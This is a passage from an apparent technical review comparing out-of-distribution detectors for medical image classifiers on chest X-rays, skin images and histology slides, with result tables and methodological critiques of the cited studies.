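At the last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis detector is slightly worse than MSP, as it was on fractures. At its best module, it beats ODIN in every column. Its low ranking by Berger and colleagues may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer, though fractures could behave differently from pacemakers. A hospital could not find the best module without OOD examples of the right kind. The sum without the last hidden layer is more realistic because it weights the remaining layers equally. It still beats ODIN in three of the four columns, even though Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned ODIN on OOD images. But they left out the last hidden layer after seeing how badly it performed.

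They next split each network into four consecutive branches, at the points where it reduces the size of its feature maps, and used each branch as a separate detector. The distance at each module, dₗ, first had to be put on a common scale, using its mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ on the training images:

s_b(x) = Σₗ (dₗ(x) − μₗ) / σₗ

The sum runs over the modules in branch b. With ResNet18, and using only the distances after ReLUs, the AUROCs were:

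| OOD images | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Branch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | 0.636 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.762 |
| Women (with a small pixel perturbation) | 0.649 | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.714 |

Pacemakers were easiest to detect in the fourth branch and women in the third, which Anthony and Kamnitsas took as further evidence that no single depth suits every OOD pattern. This evidence from real images is rather weak, because the third branch beat the fourth by only 0.007 for women, and a hospital that used the fourth for everything would lose almost nothing. With VGG16, the fourth branch was best for both pacemakers and women. The results for squares and rings are stronger evidence, and all four columns of the earlier table support the advice against relying on the last hidden layer.

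Anthony and Kamnitsas also combined the four branches into a system that flags an image if any branch does. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD images, was 71.4% over the two tasks, against 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. They chose the thresholds using the same kinds of OOD image, so they describe the result as an upper bound. False alarms also accumulate across the branches. Four independent detectors that each flagged 5% of ID images would together flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Gutbrod and colleagues included a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector in their later comparison on histology, endoscopy and brain MRI.

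Even at a well-chosen layer, a detector's score for the same OOD object depends partly on what the classifier has learned to recognise. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested networks trained to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area on an X-ray. The team added squares covering 1% of the image and measured the Mahalanobis distance at the best-performing layer. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, with AUROC falling by an average of 6.31% from the brightest to the darkest. When the networks were retrained on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts and tested with the same squares, the pattern reversed, and AUROC fell by 4.28% from the darkest to the brightest.

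### Side views and other body parts

Some OOD classes are so easy that almost any detector does well. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) separated side views from frontal ones with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make realistic images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Karimi and colleagues trained theirs on frontal X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. For each new image, they searched for the generator input that reproduced it most closely. They then compared the result with the original using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and classified the image as OOD if the p-value was below 0.05.

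The best version had 97.5% accuracy and 100% precision, and it detected 95% of the side views. The "100% detection performance" in the paper's conclusion therefore describes the precision. Together, these figures imply that half the test images were side views, so chance accuracy was 50%.

Karimi and colleagues also tried Canny edge detection, a classical method for finding outlines without a neural network. It reached 83% accuracy and a histogram-based method reached 73.5%, compared with 97.5% for the GAN and 50% for chance. A side view has such a different outline that a high score on it mostly reflects the ease of the task. The GAN's accuracy therefore does not show that it is a better detector than one with an AUROC of 0.58 on fractures. Karimi and colleagues ran no other deep detector on these images and did not test the GAN on unseen diseases.

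Lowering the threshold on reconstruction error from 0.20 to 0.15 raised accuracy from 82.5% to 97.5%. The paper does not describe a separate set of images for choosing this threshold or state how many images were tested. With side views as the ID class and frontal views as OOD, the best accuracy was 92.5%.

X-rays of other body parts are similarly easy to detect. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* includes a test with 400 chest X-rays and 400 bone X-rays. The Mahalanobis detector ranked first, but detectors based on confidence and energy also had consistently high AUROCs. Because nearly every detector did well, the ranking is of little use in choosing one for harder cases.

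### Children's X-rays and images from another hospital

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, tested one system on easy and harder classes. The system uses a method from factory quality control. It computes the mean feature vector of the training images and measures each training image's distance from it. It flags a new image as OOD if the image's distance from that vector is more than three standard deviations from the training images' average distance.

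They compared three ways of obtaining the features. One was an autoencoder. The other two were versions of VGG16 trained to separate healthy from abnormal chest X-rays: an ordinary classifier, and a contrastive network, which learns to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart. For each they tried the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors:

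cos(z, μ) = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

The in-distribution (ID) images came from the NIH collection, and the first out-of-distribution (OOD) set consisted of CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-ray images. Sensitivity is the share of OOD images detected, and specificity is the share of ID images accepted.

| Features | Cosine: sensitivity / specificity | Mahalanobis: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
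| Autoencoder | 0.912 / 0.944 | 0.905 / 0.951 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.984 / 0.991 | 0.971 / 0.985 |
| Contrastive network | 0.932 / 0.948 | 0.929 / 0.943 |

Cosine similarity with the ordinary classifier worked best. The choice of features mattered more than the choice of distance, which never changed sensitivity by more than 0.013. The best features depended on the task. On small CT slices, where Zamzmi and colleagues tried to separate one viewing direction from two others, the contrastive network worked best and the autoencoder detected only 1.4% of OOD slices with cosine similarity.

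The figures were lower on harder X-rays. With adults as the ID class and children as OOD, sensitivity was 0.854 and specificity 0.851. Deep SVDD, a competing method that trains a network to enclose normal images in a small sphere, had a sensitivity of 0.685 and a specificity of 0.834. The drop in specificity is puzzling, because changing only the OOD images would not change the share of adult X-rays the detector accepts. Something else, such as the threshold or the adult X-rays, must have differed between the tests. A specificity of 0.851 means a false alarm on about 15% of adult X-rays, whereas a three-standard-deviation limit would flag only 0.3% of values from a normal distribution.

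Zamzmi and colleagues also set the limits on NIH X-rays and tested the detector on PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Spain, where sensitivity was 0.852 and specificity 0.826. Cao and colleagues had paired the same two collections, so this result strengthens the suspicion that Cao's detectors were responding to the hospital. Under the OpenOOD convention, an alarm on a PadChest X-ray of a known disease would be an error. A Spanish hospital that used this detector with the NIH limits could expect an alarm on most of its images.

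The children's X-rays also came from a separate collection. Zamzmi and colleagues therefore warn that an alarm cannot be attributed to age, because the hospital or the way the images were taken could have triggered it. They also note that some patients in the children's collection were as old as 18 and looked much like adults.

Their system can watch for gradual changes in a hospital's images as well. In a simulation with 100 X-rays a day, the share of non-chest images rose from at most 1% in the first month to 2–4% in the second. The average for a single day barely registers such a change. Suppose ID images have a mean similarity of 0.90 and OOD images 0.50. Three OOD images in 100 lower the day's average to 0.888, and if daily averages have a standard deviation of 0.01, this is well within the limit of 0.87. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the daily shortfalls:

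Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ + k)

Here xᵢ is the average on day i, μ is its usual value, and k is a small allowance. With k = 0.005, the sum in this example falls by 0.007 a day and passes an alarm level of −0.04 on the sixth day. In the simulation, CUSUM raised the alarm on the first day of the change. When 3–5% of the images were of children, it also responded quickly, but gave some false alarms before the change began.

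### Feature-based and confidence-based detectors in recent comparisons

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) again used children's X-rays as the OOD class, with a general-purpose vision network that was not retrained on medical images. Feature-based detectors did far better than MSP and ODIN, which both had an AUROC of 0.716. A version of the Mahalanobis detector that first normalises the features scored 0.931, and a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.906. The paper's own detector, also called MaRS, scored 0.940. It uses an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the feature vector and measures the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction error, so an unusual kind of error counts for more than a large but common one. Scoring reconstruction error by its size alone gave 0.927.

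This reverses the ranking that Berger and colleagues found, but the two tests have little in common. Fractures are a semantic shift within one collection, while the children's X-rays are a covariate shift and come from another collection. The classifier was also weaker here, because Di Salvo and colleagues trained only a single layer on top of the fixed network to produce the confidence scores. The identical AUROCs of MSP and ODIN suggest that ODIN's pixel changes had little or no effect, although these changes accounted for its whole lead on fractures. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against ODIN, though it is good evidence for using features on this kind of shift.

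In their review of earlier work, Karimi and colleagues quote AUROCs for detecting COVID-19 as an unseen disease on X-rays of 0.529 for MSP, 0.467 for ODIN and 0.805 for a nearest-neighbour detector. The feature-based detector again did best, and ODIN did no better than MSP. However, public collections of COVID-19 X-rays often combine images from many hospitals, so the disease may not be the only difference between these images and the ID ones. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) has the same problem, because it takes five unseen findings from the NIH collection as near-OOD images but draws its ID COVID-19 class from other sources.

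Detectors that use a model's internal features do not always outperform those that use its output. In *CheXmask-U* (2025), the model marks anatomical landmarks on a chest X-ray, and the uncertainty of its predictions gave an AUROC of 0.98. Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector applied to the model's internal features, reached 0.93. In a second version of the model, the figures were 0.93 and 0.89. Uncertainty about a landmark's position is quite different from a class probability, so this result is not evidence for MSP, but it shows that a model's output can contain more useful information than its features.

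The label "OOD" can also refer to a different task. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) uses it for six findings absent from the training labels, including goiter and scoliosis. Entrants had to recognise these findings instead of rejecting the images, so the scores cannot be used to rank detectors.

Anthony and Kamnitsas found another reason not to choose a detector by AUROC alone. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), they concluded that feature-based detectors were better at identifying OOD images, partly because unfamiliar objects do not reliably make a classifier less confident, but that confidence-based detectors were better at identifying images the classifier got wrong. For example, a pacemaker may be easy to detect in the features but have no effect on the diagnosis of pleural effusion. A system that rejects every X-ray showing a pacemaker will score well on OOD detection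 while sending radiologists cases that the classifier could have handled.

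## Skin images: unseen conditions and visual artefacts

Hundreds of conditions affect the skin, and most are too rare to supply enough images for training. A skin classifier will therefore keep receiving images of diseases it was not trained on. Skin images also often contain rulers, ink marks and colour charts, which are unrelated to the disease but can change the diagnosis. Researchers have compared detectors on both problems, and those best at detecting rulers have done poorly on rare diseases.

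Many of these studies use dermoscopy images. Hong and colleagues explain that a dermatoscope combines a magnifying lens with strong lighting and reduces surface reflections, which makes deeper skin structures visible.

### From healthy skin to unrelated images

In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*, Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020) assembled a collection of OOD sets because skin cancer classification had no suitable benchmark. They trained four different networks on ID images from ISIC 2019, a public dermoscopy collection, and compared the Mahalanobis detector with two versions of a detector that uses Gram matrices.

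A Gram matrix records which of a network's feature maps are active together. If F is the output of one layer, with one row for each feature map, then

G = F Fᵀ

and each entry of G measures how strongly two maps respond at the same places in the image. The detector stores the smallest value λ and the largest value Λ that each entry takes among the training images of a class. For a new image that the network assigns to this class, an entry g adds the following deviation:

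- 0, if g lies between λ and Λ
- (λ − g) / |λ|, if g is too small
- (g − Λ) / |Λ|, if g is too large

If the training values ran from 2 to 10, for example, a value of 7 would add nothing, 12 would add 0.2 and 1 would add 0.5. The detector divides each layer's total deviation by its usual size, then sums the results over all layers. Pacheco and colleagues proposed a version called Gram-OOD*, which first rescales the Gram values to a common range so that no layer dominates. Neither version needs OOD examples, whereas the Mahalanobis detector used them to weight its layers. Pacheco and colleagues label their Mahalanobis results "unbiased", presumably because the OOD images used for this weighting did not come from the test set.

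The table shows the share of OOD images that each detector rejected when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images, averaged over the four networks. The two "B-box" sets are probably skin images with a black box over the lesion or over 70% of the picture.

| OOD set | Content | Mahalanobis | Gram-OOD | Gram-OOD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm-Skin | Patches of skin cropped from ISIC images | 37% | 75% | 75% |
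| Clin-Skin | Healthy skin | 70% | 82% | 83% |
| B-box | Skin image, partly covered | 91% | 87% | 95% |
| B-box-70 | Skin image, mostly covered | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Everyday photographs | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| NCT | Slides of bowel tissue | 90% | 99% | 100% |

On skin patches from the same collection, both Gram detectors rejected twice as many images as the Mahalanobis detector. On everyday photographs, the Mahalanobis detector matched Gram-OOD* and beat the original Gram-OOD with three of the four networks. The Gram detectors did better again on bowel tissue, which is as different from dermoscopy as everyday photographs are, so distance from the training data alone does not determine which detector performs best.

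Even the nearest of these sets is easier than detecting an unfamiliar disease, because its patches contain no lesion and a detector can succeed by responding to that absence. Pacheco and colleagues tested the harder case on the ISIC 2019 challenge, whose test set had an "unknown" class that the training labels did not cover. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56, depending on the network, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for Gram-OOD and 0.69 to 0.70 for Gram-OOD*.

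Gram-OOD* had an AP of 0.31 to 0.34, a modest gain over the Mahalanobis detector, which had an AP of 0.20 to 0.22 and ranked the images almost at random. An AP of about 0.2 from a near-random ranking suggests that about a fifth of the images were unknown. A later ensemble that used an adapted version of Gram-OOD* took first place on the challenge's live leaderboard. That position reflects how well the whole system classified lesions, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector works alone.

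### Rare conditions as the OOD class

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, built a larger test of unseen diseases from 14,427 cases at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. The photographs vary in lighting, background and body part, unlike dermoscopy images, which show a well-lit lesion in close-up. Google's *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2022) compares detecting unseen diseases to telling a truck from a pickup truck.

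Roy and colleagues counted a condition as ID if it had at least 100 cases. This gave 26 common conditions and 199 rare ones, and they divided the rare conditions so that none appeared in more than one part of the data:

| | Common conditions (cases) | Rare conditions (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 (8,854) | 68 (1,111) |
| Validation | 26 (1,251) | 66 (1,082) |
| Test | 26 (1,192) | 65 (937) |

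They also kept all of each patient's images in the same part and balanced the parts by skin type and by how dangerous the conditions are. The strict separation of rare conditions may make detection look harder than it would be in a clinic, where some rare diseases would also have appeared in the training data.

Since rare cases were available for training, Roy and colleagues could use them in the classifier itself. A simple way to do this is to add one extra class, a "reject bucket", for all of them. But the 68 rare conditions look very different from one another, and a single class has to cover them all. Their own method, the hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss, gives each rare condition its own class, so the network has 94 outputs. The OOD score is the total probability of the rare classes:

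p(out | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over the 68 rare conditions c

If the network gives the most likely common condition a probability of 0.30 and ten rare conditions 0.05 each, the rare conditions sum to 0.50, even though none of them comes close to 0.30 alone. The detector can therefore give a high score to a disease that slightly resembles several known rare diseases but does not closely resemble any of them.

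Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

L = L_fine + λ · L_coarse

L_fine is the usual −log p(y | x) for the correct condition y. L_coarse is −log p(out | x) if the condition is rare and −log(1 − p(out | x)) if it is common. Suppose the correct condition is rare and receives a probability of 0.2, while the other rare conditions together receive 0.5. Then p(out | x) is 0.7, so L_fine is −log 0.2 = 1.61 and L_coarse is −log 0.7 = 0.36. L_coarse is small because the network mostly confused one rare condition with another, which does not harm the OOD score.

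Roy and colleagues compared this method with existing ones on the same pretrained network. One of these, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly for images of rare conditions, so that their MSP falls.

| Detector | Rare cases in training | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | No | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| MSP | No | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | Yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
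| One reject bucket | Yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes, λ = 0 | Yes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| HOD, λ = 0.1 | Yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| HOD, λ = 1 | Yes | 0.713 | 50.5% |

Most of the improvement over the reject bucket came from splitting it into 68 classes. The coarse penalty added only 0.011 to the AUROC, about the same as the standard deviation over five training runs (0.010). Roy and colleagues also seem to have chosen λ = 0.1 after comparing results on the test set. The penalty had a larger effect on the FPR at 95% TPR, which fell from 72.9% to 65.9% but remained high.

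The Mahalanobis detector came last, with an AUROC 0.040 below MSP's. Roy and colleagues attribute this to having too few training cases. A covariance matrix for 512 features has more than 131,000 distinct entries, and some common conditions have only about a hundred cases. They also measured the distance at the last hidden layer, which later proved a poor choice on chest X-rays.

A fair comparison with MSP has to allow for the labelled rare cases that HOD needs. Roy and colleagues repeated the training with fewer of them:

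| Rare conditions in training | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MSP) | 0 | 0.721 |
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

With 17 rare conditions, HOD was barely better than MSP. A developer would need several hundred labelled cases before HOD clearly outperformed MSP. Roy and colleagues conclude that more rare conditions might help, since the AUROC was still rising, but the last two additions raised it by only 0.013 and 0.007.

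### What pretraining and ensembles added

Roy and colleagues pretrained all the networks on other images before training them on the labelled skin cases, and compared four kinds of pretraining. Two used labelled everyday photographs, one from ImageNet and the other from the much larger JFT collection (this version is called BiT-L). The other two, SimCLR and MICLe, started from ImageNet and continued on unlabelled skin images, mostly from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. SimCLR trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one photograph, and MICLe does the same with different photographs of one case.

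| Pretraining | Reject bucket | HOD | Ensemble of five HOD networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.792 |
| BiT-L | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.816 |
| SimCLR | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| MICLe | 0.767 | 0.788 | 0.805 |

HOD and averaging the scores of five networks each improved the AUROC with every kind of pretraining. But HOD reduced accuracy on the common conditions by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points in every row of the table except BiT-L, three of the four.

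The best result, an AUROC of 0.830, came from an ensemble of three BiT-L and two MICLe networks, all trained with HOD. Roy and colleagues selected the five from 40 trained networks by greedy search, repeatedly adding the one that most improved performance on the validation cases. The mixed ensemble's AUROC was 0.014 higher than that of an ensemble of five BiT-L networks, and it also had the highest accuracy on common conditions, 76.3%. Networks with different pretraining disagreed more often than those differing only in their random starting weights, which probably explains the gain.

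Roy and colleagues also estimated the possible consequences of errors by assigning a penalty of 1 to every wrong diagnosis, including any diagnosis of a rare disease as a common one, and 0.5 to a refusal to diagnose a common disease. At every threshold they tried, the mixed ensemble had a lower total penalty than five ImageNet networks with a reject bucket. The total was lowest when the system caught 92% of the rare cases. A dermatologist checked the penalties, but they are rough approximations, and a missed melanoma receives the same penalty as a missed harmless rash.

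### Skin tones in the test set

Doctors often describe skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1 (palest) to type 6 (darkest). Roy and colleagues knew the skin type for 1,543 of their 2,129 test cases and calculated a separate AUROC for each group.

| Skin type | Common-condition cases | Rare-condition cases | AUROC of the mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 209 | 127 | 0.829 |
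| 3 | 364 | 249 | 0.843 |
| 4 | 333 | 215 | 0.848 |
| 5 and 6 | 28 | 18 | 0.943 |

The detector appeared to work best on the darkest skin, but this group makes up only 3% of the cases with a known skin type. Moving one of the group's 18 rare cases from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/18, or about 0.056. The result shows no sign of worse performance on dark skin, but it is far too uncertain to rule that out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) also evaluated fairness across skin tones.

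### Rulers and wrong diagnoses

Doctors sometimes photograph a lesion beside a ruler. Anthony and Kamnitsas used such images in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* to test OOD detection separately from the prediction of wrong diagnoses. They sorted the D7P skin collection by hand and trained classifiers on images without rulers to tell a nevus (an ordinary mole) from other lesions. They held back a tenth of these images, about 140, as the ID test set and used 250 images with a ruler as the OOD set.

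For each ruler image they also made a counterfactual, a copy without the ruler:

1. They marked the ruler's pixels by hand.
2. They covered those pixels with skin from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges.
3. They ran the classifier on both versions and compared the diagnoses.

They avoided generative models for this step because these might add artefacts or change the lesion. The comparison shows whether the ruler made a correct diagnosis wrong, made a wrong diagnosis correct or made no difference. Without the copy, a correct diagnosis that depends on the ruler would look like any other correct diagnosis.

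The researchers scored 16 detectors in two ways. The shift AUROC measures how well a detector separates images with rulers from images without them. The failure AUROC measures how well it separates wrong diagnoses from correct ones, whether or not the image contains a ruler. The table shows some of the results for skin images.

| Detector | Shift, ResNet18 | Failure, ResNet18 | Shift, VGG16 | Failure, VGG16 |
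|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.519 | 0.620 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.527 | 0.619 |
| ODIN | 0.646 | 0.586 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| DICE | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.577 | 0.592 |
| Mahalanobis, early layer | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.725 | 0.578 |
| Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.738 | 0.568 |

DICE, a confidence-based detector, discards the less important weights in the classifier's last layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned its settings on OOD images, as they did for ODIN, so its results are upper bounds.

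MSP could not detect rulers at all, and some rulers raised the classifier's confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that parts of a ruler can resemble patterns associated with one of the diagnoses in the training images. The Mahalanobis detectors detected rulers much more easily, but were slightly worse than MSP at predicting errors.

A detector can identify shifted images perfectly and still predict the classifier's errors no better than chance. Suppose a classifier is right on 70 of 100 images with rulers and on 70 of 100 images without them. A perfect ruler detector has a shift AUROC of 1 but a failure AUROC of 0.5, because half of the wrong diagnoses and half of the correct ones come from images with rulers. To predict errors, a detector needs information about how clearly the lesion fits one diagnosis, and the classifier's probabilities contain some of that information.

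On skin images, there is fairly little evidence of a trade-off between detecting shift and predicting errors. With ResNet18, MSP's failure AUROC was only 0.019 higher than the Mahalanobis detector's, and DICE did better than MSP on both shift and failure AUROC. The gap in failure AUROC between MSP and the Mahalanobis detector was much wider on breast ultrasound images, where the unfamiliar objects were written annotations. On those images, the Mahalanobis detector with ResNet18 had a shift AUROC of 0.771 and a failure AUROC of 0.527, compared with 0.558 and 0.663 for MSP.

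The counterfactuals showed that the failure AUROC also has a weakness. When Anthony and Kamnitsas used MSP to discard uncertain predictions, the remaining ones were more accurate, but a larger share of the correct diagnoses on OOD images depended on the artefact. The metric counts these diagnoses as successes, although the model would get them wrong if rulers were no longer correlated with one kind of lesion. Filtering with the Mahalanobis detector removed more OOD images, but the remaining predictions were sometimes less accurate than the full set. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore applied both filters in turn, which gave the most trustworthy predictions of the options they tried but rejected more images.

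### Ink marks and colour charts

A feature-based detector that finds rulers may still miss other artefacts. For their 2026 study of 40 detectors, Anthony and colleagues labelled the artefacts in the ISIC images by hand, noting the colour of ink marks and of the colour charts that some clinics place beside a lesion. They trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 images without artefacts and used another 6,316 as the ID test set.

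They then sorted the artefacts by how closely their colour matched the lesions. The average lesion colour, from a sample of 100 images, was (176, 116, 77) in red, green and blue values. An orange chart averaged (207, 123, 48), so its distance from the lesion colour is

√((207 − 176)² + (123 − 116)² + (48 − 77)²) = 43

The distance for black charts is 124. Anthony and colleagues called a chart "similar" if its distance was below 90, which covered red, orange and yellow charts. Red was the only ink that counted as similar.

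The next table gives the share of artefact images that each detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 80% of clean images, so lower is better. The classifier is a ResNet18.

| Detector | Charts, similar | Charts, dissimilar | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.0% | 74.8% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| ODIN | 17.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% | 52.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 10.1% | 11.4% | 24.1% | 56.7% |
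| Mahalanobis | 0.5% | 1.4% | 54.2% | 63.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect on charts, where MSP was nearly useless, but MSP did better on green, purple and black ink. All these figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best settings separately for each kind of artefact.

As with the squares on chest X-rays, most detectors did worse on artefacts with dissimilar colours. This is surprising, because an object that looks less like the training images should be easier to detect. Across the real ink and chart images, AUROC fell by an average of 0.071 for feature-based detectors and 0.015 for confidence-based ones. One possible reason is that artefact colour tended to change the features in directions that already vary widely among training images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour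 narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors, though not for all.

The size of the effect for ink is uncertain because only 22 images had red ink alone. The reported significance test compares 25 trained networks on the same images, so it cannot show whether another 22 images would give the same result. The charts are better evidence because 947 similar and 1,186 dissimilar images remained after the researchers excluded large or multicoloured charts. The researchers also recoloured the charts digitally and again found lower AUROCs for dissimilar colours with most detectors, so other differences between the images are unlikely to have caused the gap.

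Failing to detect ink can matter more than failing to detect a ruler that doesn't change the diagnosis. Purple ink, by far the most common colour with 1,481 images, lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and black ink by about 9.

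## Histology: unseen tissue, scanners and stains

Pathologists diagnose many diseases from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains, mounts on glass and scans. The usual stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A whole-slide image can contain billions of pixels, so software normally divides it into small squares called patches. Researchers have mostly compared OOD detectors on single patches, although a hospital has to accept or reject the whole slide.

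A different stain or scanner changes how the whole slide looks, including familiar tissue, whereas a ruler or an ink mark covers only part of a skin image. A detector can therefore separate slides from two laboratories without responding to the disease, the same problem that arises with chest X-rays from two hospitals.

### How a change of laboratory can inflate the AUROC

Suppose hospital A prepared all the ID slides and hospital B prepared all the slides with an unseen tumour. If both groups of scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by d, then

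AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the tumour raises the average score by 0.3, the AUROC is only 0.58. If hospital B's scanner and stain add another 1.5, it rises to 0.90, although the detector is no better at recognising the tumour. Familiar tissue from hospital B would expose the problem. The detector would separate it from hospital A's slides with an AUROC of 0.86, and from the tumour slides with an AUROC of 0.58.

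In an experiment in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, researchers deliberately trained classifiers only on slides from their own centre to distinguish follicular lymphoma from a benign condition that resembles it. The classifiers had a perfect AUROC on validation slides from the same centre but only 0.63 to 0.69 on slides from elsewhere. The researchers then used Monte Carlo dropout to measure how much the predictions varied between repeated runs. A threshold on this variation that rejected at most 10% of predictions on internal slides rejected more than half on external slides.

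Those alarms were useful because the classifiers were unreliable on the external slides. But if the external slides had also shown an unfamiliar disease, the same figures would have looked like evidence that the detector could recognise the disease.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by taking the ID and OOD images from the same source, or by adding familiar tissue from every source to the ID test set. In *SOoD*, Bozorgtabar, Vray and colleagues (2021) recommended something closer to the second approach for colorectal tissue, arguing that a practical detector has to find unseen tissue types despite changes in the image data. MIDOG, the histology part of OpenMIBOOD, also includes images from different scanners.

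### Lymphoma and foreign tissue

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained classifiers to distinguish normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer that had spread to the nodes. Their OOD images showed lymph nodes with lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells.

They compared detectors that make several predictions for each image. If there are M predictions and the m-th gives class c a probability of p_c⁽ᵐ⁾, the average probability and its entropy are

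p̄_c = (1/M) Σₘ p_c⁽ᵐ⁾

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

High entropy suggests an OOD image. For example, if one prediction gives cancer a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.06, so the high score comes from the disagreement between them.

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both need several runs to make these predictions. Linmans and colleagues proposed a multi-head network, whose output branches make all the predictions in a single run. They trained the branches together, using a "meta-loss" that distributes the training signal among them so that they specialise differently. The network uses much less memory and computing time than ten separate networks.

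Linmans and colleagues reported the following results, with intervals for the AUROC in brackets:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.842 (0.775–0.913) | 45.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.883 (0.815–0.941) | 48.3% |
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 0.868 (0.799–0.929) | 43.4% |
| Multi-head network, ten heads | 0.917 (0.863–0.965) | 28.9% |

The multi-head network came first on both measures, but its inventors ran the comparison and the intervals overlap considerably. The order of the other detectors is even less certain. In the conference abstract, Linmans and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.865 for Monte Carlo dropout, which would put it just behind the ensemble. In the same abstract, the multi-head network's AUROC was 0.874 without the meta-loss, hardly better than the ensemble's, and 0.887 with it, though apparently in a different configuration from the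 best one.

Monte Carlo dropout did worse in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, where it was the least useful method tested for improving predictions and finding wrong ones. Deep ensembles did best, but were often only negligibly better than averaging the predictions for several altered copies of an image. None of the methods added much to the ordinary softmax probability. These results concern wrong diagnoses, so they don't directly contradict the lymphoma result, but they give little reason to prefer dropout.

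In *Predictive uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues (2023) returned to lymphoma and added a second task. Its ID images were prostate biopsies, and its OOD images were prostate biopsies that also contained pieces of bowel. The bowel lies next to the prostate, so a biopsy needle can pick up both.

Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, objected that a piece of bowel doesn't necessarily change a prostate diagnosis. In such a case, they argue, the detector should raise an alarm only if the classifier gets the diagnosis wrong. They also considered some of the tissue in the 2023 study too easy to tell apart, and noted that its internal datasets prevent other researchers from reproducing the work. Private slides also make it harder to check for differences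 in preparation. Readers can't tell from either study's AUROC for lymphoma how much of the separation came from the disease and how much from the laboratory.

### Unseen classes from the same dataset

Oh and colleagues took their unseen tissue from the same public datasets as the ID images. BreakHis contains four benign and four malignant kinds of breast tumour. NCT-CRC contains nine types of patch from colorectal slides, including tumour, muscle, fat and empty background. The researchers left some classes out of training and used them as the OOD set, then repeated this with other classes until each had been OOD once. All the images were stained with H&E, which avoids a weakness of the lymph node test by Cao and colleagues, in which some OOD tissue had other stains.

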